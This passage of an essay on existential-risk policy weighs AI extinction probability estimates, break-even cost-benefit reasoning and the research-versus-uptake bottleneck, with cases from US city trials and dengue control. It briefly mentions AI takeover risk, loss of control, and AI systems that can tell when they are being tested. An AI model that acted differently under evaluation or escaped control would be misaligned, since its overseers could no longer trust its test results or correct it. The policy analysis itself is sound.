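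Sandman thinks the main argument of the 2016 report survives the correction. The argument is that people take precautions against car crashes although they know they are unlikely to die in one, so they could do the same for unlikely catastrophes. That is probably right, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues could have made the same argument without the number. Sandman also doubts that a sound number would have persuaded many more people, because people tend to round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible".

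### The argument against using AI extinction estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials are making a similar mistake with AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so it has to be able to explain any probability it relies on.
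2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a reliable theory, or by her own judgement.
3. No past case is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory is good enough to derive the probability.
5. Forecasters' judgements differ enormously, and nobody can check whose are best.
6. The estimates are probably too high.
7. So governments shouldn't use them to justify costly policies such as restricting AI development.

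For premises 3 and 4, they contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. With AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will develop and how people will govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

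The evidence for premise 5 comes from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

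Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

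That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and few of the questions are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. So given enough time, researchers could test forecasters on rare events in general, but they still wouldn't know whether skill at predicting dam failures, for example, carries over to AI.

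Premise 6 is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. They acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they don't examine those reasons because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. Manheim's experts show that specialists can also be too quick to dismiss a catastrophe.

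Readers of the essay raised two objections to the conclusion. One reader pointed out that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether governments shouldn't also check that those policies would help if the risk is high.

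A government that refuses to use any estimate still has an AI policy, even if that policy is to leave developers alone. Leaving them alone is the better choice only if the risk is low enough, so in practice the government is betting that it is. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that freedom should be the default. Many people would agree, but that default could still be very dangerous.

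The other reader asked what a single probability of AI catastrophe assumes about our response. For asteroids, we can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no such baseline, since companies already make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here seems too strong, because forecasters could give conditional estimates, one for each policy a government might adopt. These would be at least as hard to justify as the single figure, but closer to what an official needs.

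### Break-even probability

An official can sometimes make a decision without knowing the probability, as long as she knows whether it is above or below a certain level. Suppose a remedy costs *c* and removes a share *r* of the risk, and the disaster would cause a loss *L*. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the remedy prevents an expected loss of *rpL*. It is worth its cost if *rpL* is greater than *c*, or in other words if *p* is greater than

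$$p^* = \frac{c}{rL}$$

This is the break-even probability. Suppose that better ventilation in public buildings would cost $2 billion and remove a fifth of the risk of a pandemic that would cause $1 trillion of damage. Then *p\** is 2 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 1 per cent over the life of the ventilation.

To decide whether to approve the ventilation, the official only needs to know whether the risk is above 1 per cent. If experts' estimates run from 2 to 20 per cent, she can approve it without finding out who is right. If they run from 0.1 to 20 per cent, she first has to find out whether the risk is above 1 per cent.

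Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The other benefits of these policies already cover their cost, so *c* and *p\** are both zero or less. Baum makes the same point about any action that reduces a risk and has no downside.

The formula is less helpful when people disagree about *L*. Some philosophers count all the people who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction, which makes *L* so large that *p\** is practically zero and almost any remedy passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is enough reason to believe.

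It also doesn't remove the need for evidence, because the official has to know *r*. If the ventilation removed only a fiftieth of the risk, *p\** would rise from 1 to 10 per cent. Someone could also easily misquote a break-even probability, as people misquoted Stern's assumption, turning "worth doing if the risk is above 1 per cent" into "experts say the risk is 1 per cent".

### What the US government should pay

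In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem of future generations by using US agencies' ordinary cost-benefit methods. They consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

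They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley then assume that:

- the package costs $400 billion, all paid at the start
- it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points
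- a catastrophe would kill five in nine of the 330 million Americans
- preventing one death is worth $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses
- benefits arrive only after ten years and lose 7 per cent of their value for each year of delay

On these assumptions, the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. That benefit is worth $1.27 trillion before discounting and $646 billion after discounting, and the discounted figure is about $1.60 for every dollar spent. Around 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case for the package doesn't depend on how much we value future people.

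Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to be cautious. The effect of changing them one at a time is:

| Change | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $1.60 |
| Cost is $320 billion, the total of their itemised guesses | $2.00 |
| Discount rate is 3% | $2.40 |
| Preventing a death is worth $11.8 million | $2.70 |
| A catastrophe kills everyone | $2.90 |
| Package lowers the risk by 0.5 points | $8.10 |
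| Package lowers the risk by 0.01 points | $0.16 |

The reduction in risk is the most important input and has the least evidence behind it. The value of preventing a death comes from many studies of what people pay for safety and what extra wages they accept for dangerous work. To support their figure for the reduction in risk, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, or one world in 1,600, so the 0.1 figure leaves little room for error.

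Ord's estimates don't enter the final sum, but they matter because the package can't remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 1.85 per cent per decade, the package has to remove about a thirtieth of it to break even. If the risk is a tenth of that, the package has to remove about a third of it.

Pandemic measures make up most of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley have a second argument for them that doesn't depend on predicting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. If such pandemics happen about once a century, the measures would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to achieve that reduction.

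Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk is about 0.4 per cent per decade, and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 per cent. Shulman and Thornley guess that work on AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over the decade. With the same cautious values, the work would be worth that cost if it removed about 0.2 per cent of the risk on the experts' estimate, or about 2 per cent on the superforecasters'. The dispute about AI probabilities therefore affects the decision only if the work would remove between about 0.2 and 2 per cent of the risk. Someone who thinks it would remove 5 per cent can support it on either estimate.

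Now suppose a strict limit on AI development would cost $3 trillion. To be worth the money, it would have to remove about two-thirds of the risk on the experts' figure, and on the superforecasters' figure it wouldn't be worth it even if it removed all the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to ask for much better evidence before a government adopts a policy like this, but their objection is much weaker against the $10 billion programme.

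These calculations all require a remedy whose cost and effect someone can at least roughly estimate. For a supervolcano that nobody knows how to prevent, there is no *c* or *r*, and so no break-even probability to compare with the geologists' estimate. Estimating *r*, in turn, usually requires knowing something about how the disaster would happen. An analyst with a fault tree can remove one cause and see how far the total risk falls, but a survey that asks experts only for their overall probability doesn't show which remedy would work.

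## Whether uptake or analysis is the bottleneck in existential-risk work

A remedy can pass a cost-benefit test and still go unused. According to premise 4, uptake now usually limits risk reduction more than analysis does. If so, a researcher with a spare month should spend it persuading someone to adopt a known remedy rather than refining an estimate.

People who hold this view often call uptake the bottleneck. The term suggests that effort spent on anything else is wasted, which is not necessarily true in policy.

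### The bottleneck as a product

Let *s* be the chance that a sound proposal for reducing some risk exists, and *u* the chance that officials adopt it if it does. The chance of both is

$$T = s \times u$$

Suppose *s* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.05, so *T* is 0.04. Perfecting the analysis would raise *s* to 1, but *T* only to 0.05. Doubling the chance of adoption would raise *T* to 0.08. Uptake is the bottleneck here in the sense that it has far more room to improve.

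Where to spend money also depends on what each improvement costs. With these numbers, raising *u* by one percentage point increases *T* as much as raising *s* by 16 points, but it might cost more than 16 times as much as raising *s* by one point. Suppose a grant could raise either *s* from 0.8 to 0.9 or *u* from 0.05 to 0.055. *T* would be 0.045 in the first case and 0.044 in the second, so the grant would do slightly more good if spent on analysis.

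The two factors may also affect each other, since officials could be more willing to adopt a proposal with better evidence. If perfecting the analysis also raised *u* from 0.05 to 0.08, *T* would reach 0.08, the same as if advocates had doubled adoption.

The formula also leaves out the harm done when officials adopt a bad proposal. Suppose that harm is half as large as the good a sound proposal does, and advocates can't tell which kind they have. Their advocacy then does more good than harm on average only if their proposal has more than a one-in-three chance of being sound. If the chance is lower than that, more effective advocacy makes things worse.

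Nobody has measured *s* or *u* for existential risks, and both must vary a lot from one risk to another. Nobody knows how to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, so *s* is close to zero for any proposal to prevent one, and persuading officials to adopt it would achieve little.

### What US cities did with remedies they had tested

The best data on whether good analysis leads to adoption come from city governments and concern matters such as overdue traffic fines. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve government services. Most of the trials tested a letter, postcard or email. In one, a city sent its usual letter to some people with unpaid fines and a simpler letter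 to others, then counted how many paid within three months.

The cities had unusually few reasons to ignore the results. Their own staff helped design each message, and their legal and communications teams were involved before each trial began. The changes were cheap, and each city received a short non-technical report and a presentation afterwards. But DellaVigna and colleagues later asked every department what it had done and found that cities had adopted the tested change in only 20 of the 73 cases (27 per cent).

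The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of the others. Adoption rose with effect size, from 17 per cent in the bottom third of trials to 38 per cent in the top third, but each third had only about 24 trials, so the rise could be due to chance. Researchers and practitioners who forecast the results had expected a much steeper rise, from 13 to 49 per cent.

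Whether the city had been sending the message before the trial mattered far more. Cities adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67 per cent) when they had, and in 6 of 52 (12 per cent) when the message was new. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues put this down mainly to organisational inertia. A department that sends a letter every year only has to change the wording, but one that created a letter for a trial has to find the staff and set up a routine to send it again. Cities that didn't adopt a new message sent nothing afterwards, rather than a version with other wording. The gap in adoption between existing and new messages was about as large online, where sending costs almost nothing, and it also appeared within individual cities, so neither postage nor differences in how well cities are run seems to explain it.

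It would be easy to conclude from this that evidence doesn't matter. However, among the 21 trials of an existing message, cities adopted 90 per cent of the changes that had a significant benefit and only 45 per cent of the rest. Combined with the totals in DellaVigna and colleagues' summary of the study, these percentages imply the following counts:

| | Trials that found a significant benefit | Of those, changes the city adopted | Share of all trials with both |
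|---|---|---|---|
| Existing message | 10 of 21 | 9 of 10 | 43% |
| New message | 23 of 52 | 1 of 23 | 2% |
| All trials | 33 of 73 | 10 of 33 | 14% |

The second and third columns correspond roughly to *s* and *u*. For existing messages, the bottleneck was analysis. If every trial had found a change that worked and cities had still adopted 90 per cent of them, the share of trials with both a working change and adoption would have risen from 43 to 90 per cent. Perfect uptake would have raised it only to 48 per cent. For new messages, the bottleneck was uptake. Perfect analysis would have raised the share from 2 to 4 per cent, while perfect uptake would have raised it to 44 per cent. The counts are small, but the contrast is too large for one or two decisions to explain.

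So for the same governments, working with the same advisers, the bottleneck depended on whether they already had a routine for carrying out the remedy. DellaVigna and colleagues mention a similar result for projects funded by the US aid agency. Those that used an existing distribution network were about three times as likely to spread widely, although they may also have been cheaper.

City officials said that it would most help them adopt a successful change if senior decision-makers made it a priority. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities gained only a third of what they could have gained from the trials.

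These results suggest that including a remedy section doesn't solve the problem of uptake. The cities had a tested remedy, written out word for word, and usually didn't use it. An author might do better to attach the remedy to something the government already does, for example by proposing an extra question in an annual safety report instead of a new agency to ask it.

Existential risks differ from traffic fines. Their remedies often cost far more and have organised opponents, which would make adoption less likely. But a minister may give more attention to a possible catastrophe than a city manager gives to a postcard.

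### Researchers, advocates and orphaned policies

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. In *We're not advertising enough* (2025), part of a series he posted under the name Mass Driver, he counts 202.5 full-time research positions in US AI governance and 55.75 advocacy positions, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks the field should have more advocates than researchers.

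He made the count in a few hours from public websites and LinkedIn pages, relied largely on job titles, and kept the list of names private. He left out his own staff of ten because he expected them to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. Some researchers also brief officials, but he still gets almost three to one after roughly allowing for this. The imbalance is probably real, though the ratio alone can't show which job is short of people.

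Green-Lowe argues that the value of support work depends on how many people it supports. A surveyor is worth paying if he saves time for a thousand builders, but not if there are only two. Likewise, a researcher who improves a policy idea helps few people if there are few advocates to present it. Green-Lowe sorts jobs by their distance from the decision. Legislators and regulators are closest, followed by advocates, people who draft bills, people who comment on the drafts, and finally academics who discuss general considerations. He places most AI governance research at the far end.

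The comparison assumes that the people acting on existential risks are already working on the right problems. If they aren't, they need analysis to redirect their work, even if there are only a few of them.

Green-Lowe's estimate of how little time officials have is harder to dismiss. He imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy. If each area has 20 topics and each topic has 25 proposals, she has one hour a year for each proposal, which he reduces to 20 or 30 minutes to allow for interruptions. He made up these round numbers as an illustration, but if they are even roughly right, most proposals will never get a careful reading unless somebody explains them to her in person.

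Later in the series, Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned policies", ideas researchers have proposed but, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out in enough detail and brought to the people who could adopt them. In 2020, for example, researchers at the think tank GovAI proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing most of the profits from a transformative system, but he says nobody has written a sample clause for a company's charter. Other researchers proposed an international hotline for AI incidents, but nobody has settled who would staff it or what the United States would do if China didn't answer.

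Some of these orphaned proposals, however, are not ready for an advocate because the analysis is unfinished. Green-Lowe admits that his own organisation never satisfactorily worked out how much insurance an AI developer should have to carry. He also knows of no concrete estimate of how much it would cost to build location tracking or an off switch into AI chips.

Drafting a bill also turns up questions that general papers miss. People who saw the Center for AI Policy's model bill often asked which government department would run the new safety office. The Center's staff had to study how several departments were organised and talk to officials before they chose the Department of Commerce.

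It may therefore be better to split the product into three factors: the chances that somebody has a good idea, that somebody turns it into a usable draft, and that officials adopt the draft. If these are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.25, the product is still 0.04, but raising the chance of a usable draft to 1 would now increase it fivefold. A funder who divides the field only into researchers and advocates could easily overlook the people who write the drafts.

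### Missing proposals or missing belief

Charbel Segerie, the head of CeSIA, argues in his 2026 essay *The bottleneck is political will, not research* that good safety practices already exist. He says nobody applies or enforces them because most AI policymakers don't believe there is a problem.

One of his examples is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. People have recommended it for years, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but it still isn't compulsory. He also cites SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' risk management. The best company scored 35 per cent, but could have scored 59 per cent by copying the best practices already in use across the industry. The ratings don't show whether the remaining 41 points require new research or only more effort.

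Segerie describes a funnel, with levels from 0 to 3, that policymakers move through as they come to understand catastrophic risk from AI and then act on it. He writes that his typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below level 0. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about this risk. The estimate is a guess based on two years of such meetings, mainly in Europe and at international organisations.

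Some of his other evidence is easier to check. About 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, but he places only about three at level 3. He also says the total has doubled roughly every five and a half months, which can't be right for the whole period. At that rate, the three doublings from five to 40 would take less than a year and a half, but they took more than three years.

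CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. It found one that used the word "takeover", and fewer than 1 per cent that explicitly mentioned existential risk. A reader had an AI model check every submission for the idea instead of the words, and found that 108 (7 per cent) raised concerns about losing control of AI. Segerie accepted this figure but replied that only about ten submissions described the danger as a threat to humanity's existence.

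Like Segerie, Green-Lowe had a stake in his conclusion, because he ran an organisation that did the work he wanted funders to pay for. Researchers who argue for more research have the same kind of stake, though they seldom mention it.

Segerie's account conflicts with the first two premises as people usually understand them. If officials mainly lack a proposal, an author should give them one. If they don't believe in the danger, they aren't yet looking for a remedy, and the author should use that space to explain the problem. Segerie leans towards the second approach, warning that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reasons for it won't be able to defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

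The two accounts can both be true, of different officials. The parliamentarians whom Control AI briefed often had to be convinced of the problem first, while some congressional staff in Washington already accepted it and wanted to know what to do. Suppose that 10 officials in 100 believe in a danger, and that 30 per cent of believers act if they have a proposal but only 5 per cent act without one. With no proposal, an average of 0.5 officials act. Giving believers a proposal raises this to 3, doubling the number of believers raises it only to 1, and doing both raises it to 6.

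On these numbers the proposal is the better choice, even though nine officials in ten don't believe in the danger. But if no officials believed in it, the proposal would achieve nothing until somebody had changed a few minds. The order of persuasion and proposal may therefore matter more than the totals. Segerie could be right about a ministry where nobody takes the risk seriously and wrong about a committee where three members already do.

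Belief and proposals can also influence each other. Research on solution aversion and fear appeals suggests that an unwelcome remedy makes people doubt the problem, while a convincing one makes them less inclined to dismiss the problem. Segerie quotes Richard Ngo's warning that awareness campaigns can backfire if the campaigners have nothing concrete to ask for, and replies that they now have plenty to ask for.

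A further difficulty for Segerie is that some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. He reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, left the 2026 AI summit in Delhi with the impression that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI, which they regard as an American preoccupation. More conversations might not persuade such people. But Ball apparently changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand, so the report may account for some of the persuasion that Segerie attributes to conversation.

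Conversation is also labour-intensive. Segerie cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and he describes this as the most effective method known. He concludes that advocates have to repeat themselves many times, through several independent organisations. That is reasonable advice, but it means a small increase in *u* could take a lot of staff time. Advocates also compete with industry for officials' attention. In 2023, according to figures he quotes, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

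### Where analysis still runs short

One reader of Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policy ideas argued that most policy ideas should be dropped before anyone drafts them, because some will turn out to be harmful or impractical. The reader quickly rated ten of the eleven on the list, judging three clearly good and a fourth good but not very important. The reader couldn't tell whether several others, including easier visas for AI researchers and compulsory insurance, would do good or harm.

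Three out of ten is slightly below the one-in-three level at which indiscriminate advocacy started to do harm in the earlier example, and four out of ten is slightly above it. But the ratings were quick opinions, a doubtful idea isn't necessarily harmful, and advocates don't pick ideas at random. They still need analysis to pick well, and their choice matters more when they are more persuasive.

Green-Lowe replied that he didn't mind five or ten ideas for every draft, but objected to people spending five or ten times as long on ideas as on drafting, since an idea should take much less work than a bill. This seems right for a simple idea, such as a duty to report incidents, but it could take years to find out whether tracking chips would prevent anything.

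A second reply is that the known measures may not be enough for the systems that worry people most. Segerie relies on a remark by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that companies could remove much of the danger by doing about 40 things, none of which seems very hard. Readers objected that the remark probably applies to systems of roughly human ability. One pointed out that if future systems keep learning after release, many of today's tests might stop working.

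Segerie concedes that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, and that systems that keep learning would probably invalidate many of today's tests. He still thinks political will comes first, partly because Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a much more serious international effort would substantially reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But much of that reduction would come from having more time for research, so Greenblatt's guess is no reason to think that research is plentiful.

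Segerie's better answer is that governments would learn whether the known measures are enough by enforcing those measures, because companies won't volunteer the evidence. This resembles Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. If he is right, *s* and *u* depend on each other.

The history of AI governance is also some reason for caution about premise 4, because a few years ago the shortage appeared to be in analysis. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced colleagues, and they didn't even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely.

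Two years later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed policies he tentatively supported, including licences to develop the most advanced models, tests by independent auditors, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. But he acknowledged that none of the twelve had received enough scrutiny and that, to his knowledge, none was detailed enough for a government to carry out immediately.

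Others in the field complained in 2023 that AI governance researchers had very few concrete requests to make of governments. One of them knew somebody who had been successfully gaining influence in government but gave it up because the researchers had nothing to ask for. This is a second-hand story about one person, but it is what we would expect if analysis were the bottleneck, because the person had a way to get proposals taken up but no proposals to make.

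Another participant replied that even the newer proposals were mostly headings such as "licensing" rather than text a legislator could put in a bill. This person thought researchers avoided writing such text partly because a bill, unlike an academic paper, leaves no room for qualifications, and partly because few researchers enjoy deciding which agency should do what.

Miotti had drafted his treaty by the end of 2023, and California's legislature was debating detailed bills a year later, so much of the missing work had begun to appear before Green-Lowe and Segerie wrote. If the bottleneck moved within about two years, it could move again. For example, a crisis could make officials suddenly willing to act before anyone had worked out how to verify an international agreement.

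Researchers themselves provide some of the best evidence that research isn't always the constraint. In May 2026 scientists, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting report. They had every reason to call for more research, and they do so at length. But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

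Their answer varies by problem. For sexual abuse images of children, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the main constraint is getting common standards adopted, along with safeguards that users can't easily remove. For loss of control, they call for basic work, such as tests that remain reliable when an AI system can tell it is being tested. Governments can't make companies pass these tests until someone develops them.

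Premise 4 is therefore probably true of measures that are ready to use, such as DNA screening and incident reporting, but doubtful for controlling much more capable AI. There is even less evidence about other existential risks, because almost all recent debate about the bottleneck has been about AI.

### If forecasts become cheap

AI may itself make some kinds of analysis less scarce. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems.

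If the AI systems can match the professionals, a government can presumably get additional forecasts for much less than the professionals would charge. It could ask for hundreds of conditional estimates, such as the chance of a serious laboratory accident with and without a new inspection rule. These would help it estimate how much of the risk a remedy removes, which is the least certain part of a break-even calculation.

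However, a contest can only use questions whose answers people will soon know. A good record on such questions would be weak evidence that an AI system can estimate the chance of human extinction, for the same reasons that apply to human forecasters. A forecast also isn't a remedy, since somebody has to think of the inspection rule before anyone can forecast its effects.

Making forecasts easier to produce also wouldn't give the staffer more time. If she has half an hour a year for each proposal and the number of proposals doubles, she has fifteen minutes for each. Segerie expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up agreement between people, which would make uptake an even tighter constraint. In the original example, perfect analysis that took no effort would still raise the total only from 0.04 to 0.05.

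He may be underestimating how much AI could help with uptake. An AI system can turn a general idea into a first draft of a bill, or summarize a long paper in one page for a busy staffer. Its forecasts might also be easier to trust, because an official could look up how it did in a public contest, while she usually can't check how often an expert has been right. If that made her more willing to believe its estimate of an ordinary risk, such as a dam failure, cheaper analysis would raise *u* as well as *s*.

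## The case for putting the remedy in the same paper

An official may be more likely to act on a risk estimate that comes with a remedy. An author with a remedy in mind may also measure different things, state her probabilities more clearly, and leave readers less room to respond badly or misuse the paper.

### Starting with the remedies

In 2011 Adam Finkel, who had run the health standards programme at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), argued that regulators should begin by asking how good the available remedies were, an approach he called solution-focused risk assessment. Regulators normally began by asking how bad a problem was and spent much less effort on what would reduce it.

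He expected this to help analysts know when to stop, because they would only need to learn enough to make a decision. He also expected officials to make more decisions that reduced risk, instead of announcing how much reduction would be ideal. They would be more likely to notice remedies that dealt with several risks at once or replaced one danger with another, and to involve the people affected in debating what to do.

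We can see the first benefit by extending the break-even calculation to two remedies. Suppose a town is choosing between two ways to control dengue fever, which mosquitoes carry. The first removes a share *r*<sub>1</sub> of the disease at a cost of *c*<sub>1</sub>, and the second removes *r*<sub>2</sub> at a cost of *c*<sub>2</sub>. If the expected loss from dengue is *pL*, the first remedy is better when

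$$(r_1 - r_2)\,pL > c_1 - c_2$$

If the two cost the same, the town only needs to know which removes more of the disease, and can choose between them without estimating *pL*. If the first removes 60 per cent, the second removes 20 per cent, and the first costs $1 million more, the town needs to know whether its expected loss from dengue is above $2.5 million. Once its analysts are sure of that, more precision won't help them choose between the two. (They may still need a better estimate to decide whether either remedy is better than doing nothing.)

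The second benefit Finkel (2014) describes in *Channeling Synthetic Biology Through "Solution-Focused Risk Assessment"* depends on the difference between a target and a remedy. His example is beryllium, a toxic metal. OSHA's limit was 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air, but samples from 1,062 inspections between 1992 and 2002 averaged 2.25. A few very dirty workplaces could have pulled up that average, so it doesn't mean that most employers broke the rule. Still, calculating a safe limit doesn't give regulators a way to clean the air. Finkel similarly criticizes the EPA, which in 2006 compared two possible annual limits for fine particles, 15 and 14 micrograms per cubic metre, with the existing one. He calls this trying out numbers, because none of the three limits was a way of reducing pollution.

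Asking a broader question can also reveal remedies that a narrow one leaves out. Regulators usually ask how much of each chemical to allow in plastic water bottles. Finkel would ask how to give people cold drinking water with perhaps 29 billion fewer bottles a year. He also discusses a proposal to put filters on the taps people drink from and slightly relax the standards for laundry and toilet water. An analyst asked only to find a safe concentration for household water would have had no reason to consider it.

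### Comparing ways to control dengue

One of Finkel's case studies is a mosquito that the company Oxitec engineered to carry a lethal gene. Its offspring die young unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline, so releasing enough of these mosquitoes should shrink the wild population. Finkel set out the need, which was to reduce dengue, and then listed his concerns about the mosquito beside those about the alternatives:

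| Way to control dengue | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Engineered mosquitoes | Possible short-term rise in transmission, mosquitoes that no longer need tetracycline, effects on animals that eat mosquitoes |
| Chemical pesticides | Ecological damage, harm to people's nerves, cancer |
| Netting | Less effective |
| Repellents | Toxic and less effective |
| Vaccine | Not yet available, cost unknown |
| Constant changes to the local environment | Cost |
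| Natural predators | Disturbed ecosystems |

In *A "solution-focused" comparative risk assessment of conventional and synthetic biology approaches*, Finkel, Trump and colleagues (2018) compared the Oxitec mosquito with its conventional alternatives. A regulator who looked only at the mosquito might reject it because its risks are unfamiliar. If she also looked at the alternatives, she would see that rejecting it means more pesticide or more dengue. Finkel tentatively concluded from his case studies that engineered organisms are more attractive when the existing situation or the alternatives are dangerous.

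The table also shows response risk, the chance that the action taken against a risk itself does harm. OSHA restricted the solvent methylene chloride in 1997, and manufacturers then promoted an unregulated substitute, 1-bromopropane, which has since caused nerve damage in workers and cancer in laboratory animals. But companies sometimes exaggerate response risk to avoid regulation. Finkel mocks the warning that firms that gave up methylene chloride would switch to something flammable. He counted 46 US accidents involving acetone between 1990 and 2004, and none happened in the kinds of work that used methylene chloride.

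*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report from a committee of the US National Research Council, had already made a similar recommendation. It advised the EPA to identify the options for reducing a risk before assessing it, so that the assessment could help officials choose between them. The committee, which included Finkel, also wanted to stop officials from influencing the results. That concern is one reason others prefer to keep risk assessment separate from risk management.

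The main danger of starting with remedies is that analysts will measure only what matters for the remedies they have thought of. In the dengue table, the open question about a vaccine was its cost. Regulators first licensed one at the end of 2015, and two years later its manufacturer announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not been infected before vaccination. Whether to vaccinate a town depended on how many of its residents had already been infected. An analyst comparing pesticides and nets had little reason to find that out, though one studying dengue for its own sake might have done so.

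Starting with remedies is also harder when hardly any exist, as with a supervolcanic eruption. Finkel's habit of asking what people need may be more useful here, because it leads back to general precautions such as food stocks.

### What a single probability assumes

A single figure for the risk of AI catastrophe depends on an assumption about how we will respond, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers implied, and that assumption is often unclear. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, which collects published forecasts, notes that they differ in time horizon, conditions and outcome.

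An author who estimates the risk separately for each possible response makes clear which response each estimate assumes. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made such estimates for an AI takeover. According to Segerie, he put the chance at about 45 per cent with roughly today's effort, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. He put it at about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. In 2026 he raised the second figure to about 19 per cent and left the first unchanged.

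The newer figures go with *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that Greenblatt worked on. *AI 2040* describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. It calls the agreement Plan A and the race to build superintelligence Plan D. Between these are a plan to sabotage China's AI projects and one to spend the American lead on safety, as thezvi explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A fifth plan would shut down AI development.

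The paper puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. If Plans A and D were the only possibilities, Greenblatt's overall estimate of takeover risk would be between 40 and 44 per cent. A reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know that he thinks an agreement would cut the risk by more than half, because someone who thought the agreement pointless could give the same figure.

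The single figure would also have hidden his change of mind. The agreement removed about 84 per cent of the risk under his old numbers and removes about 58 per cent under his new ones. But his overall estimate would have risen by only 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, because he would still think the agreement unlikely.

These are one person's judgements. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, but, as with the superforecasters, a good record is weak evidence of skill at predicting a catastrophe. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives similar figures in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. The two men worked on the same scenario, though,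 so this isn't independent confirmation, and a total catastrophe may not be quite the same as a takeover.

### How detailed the response has to be

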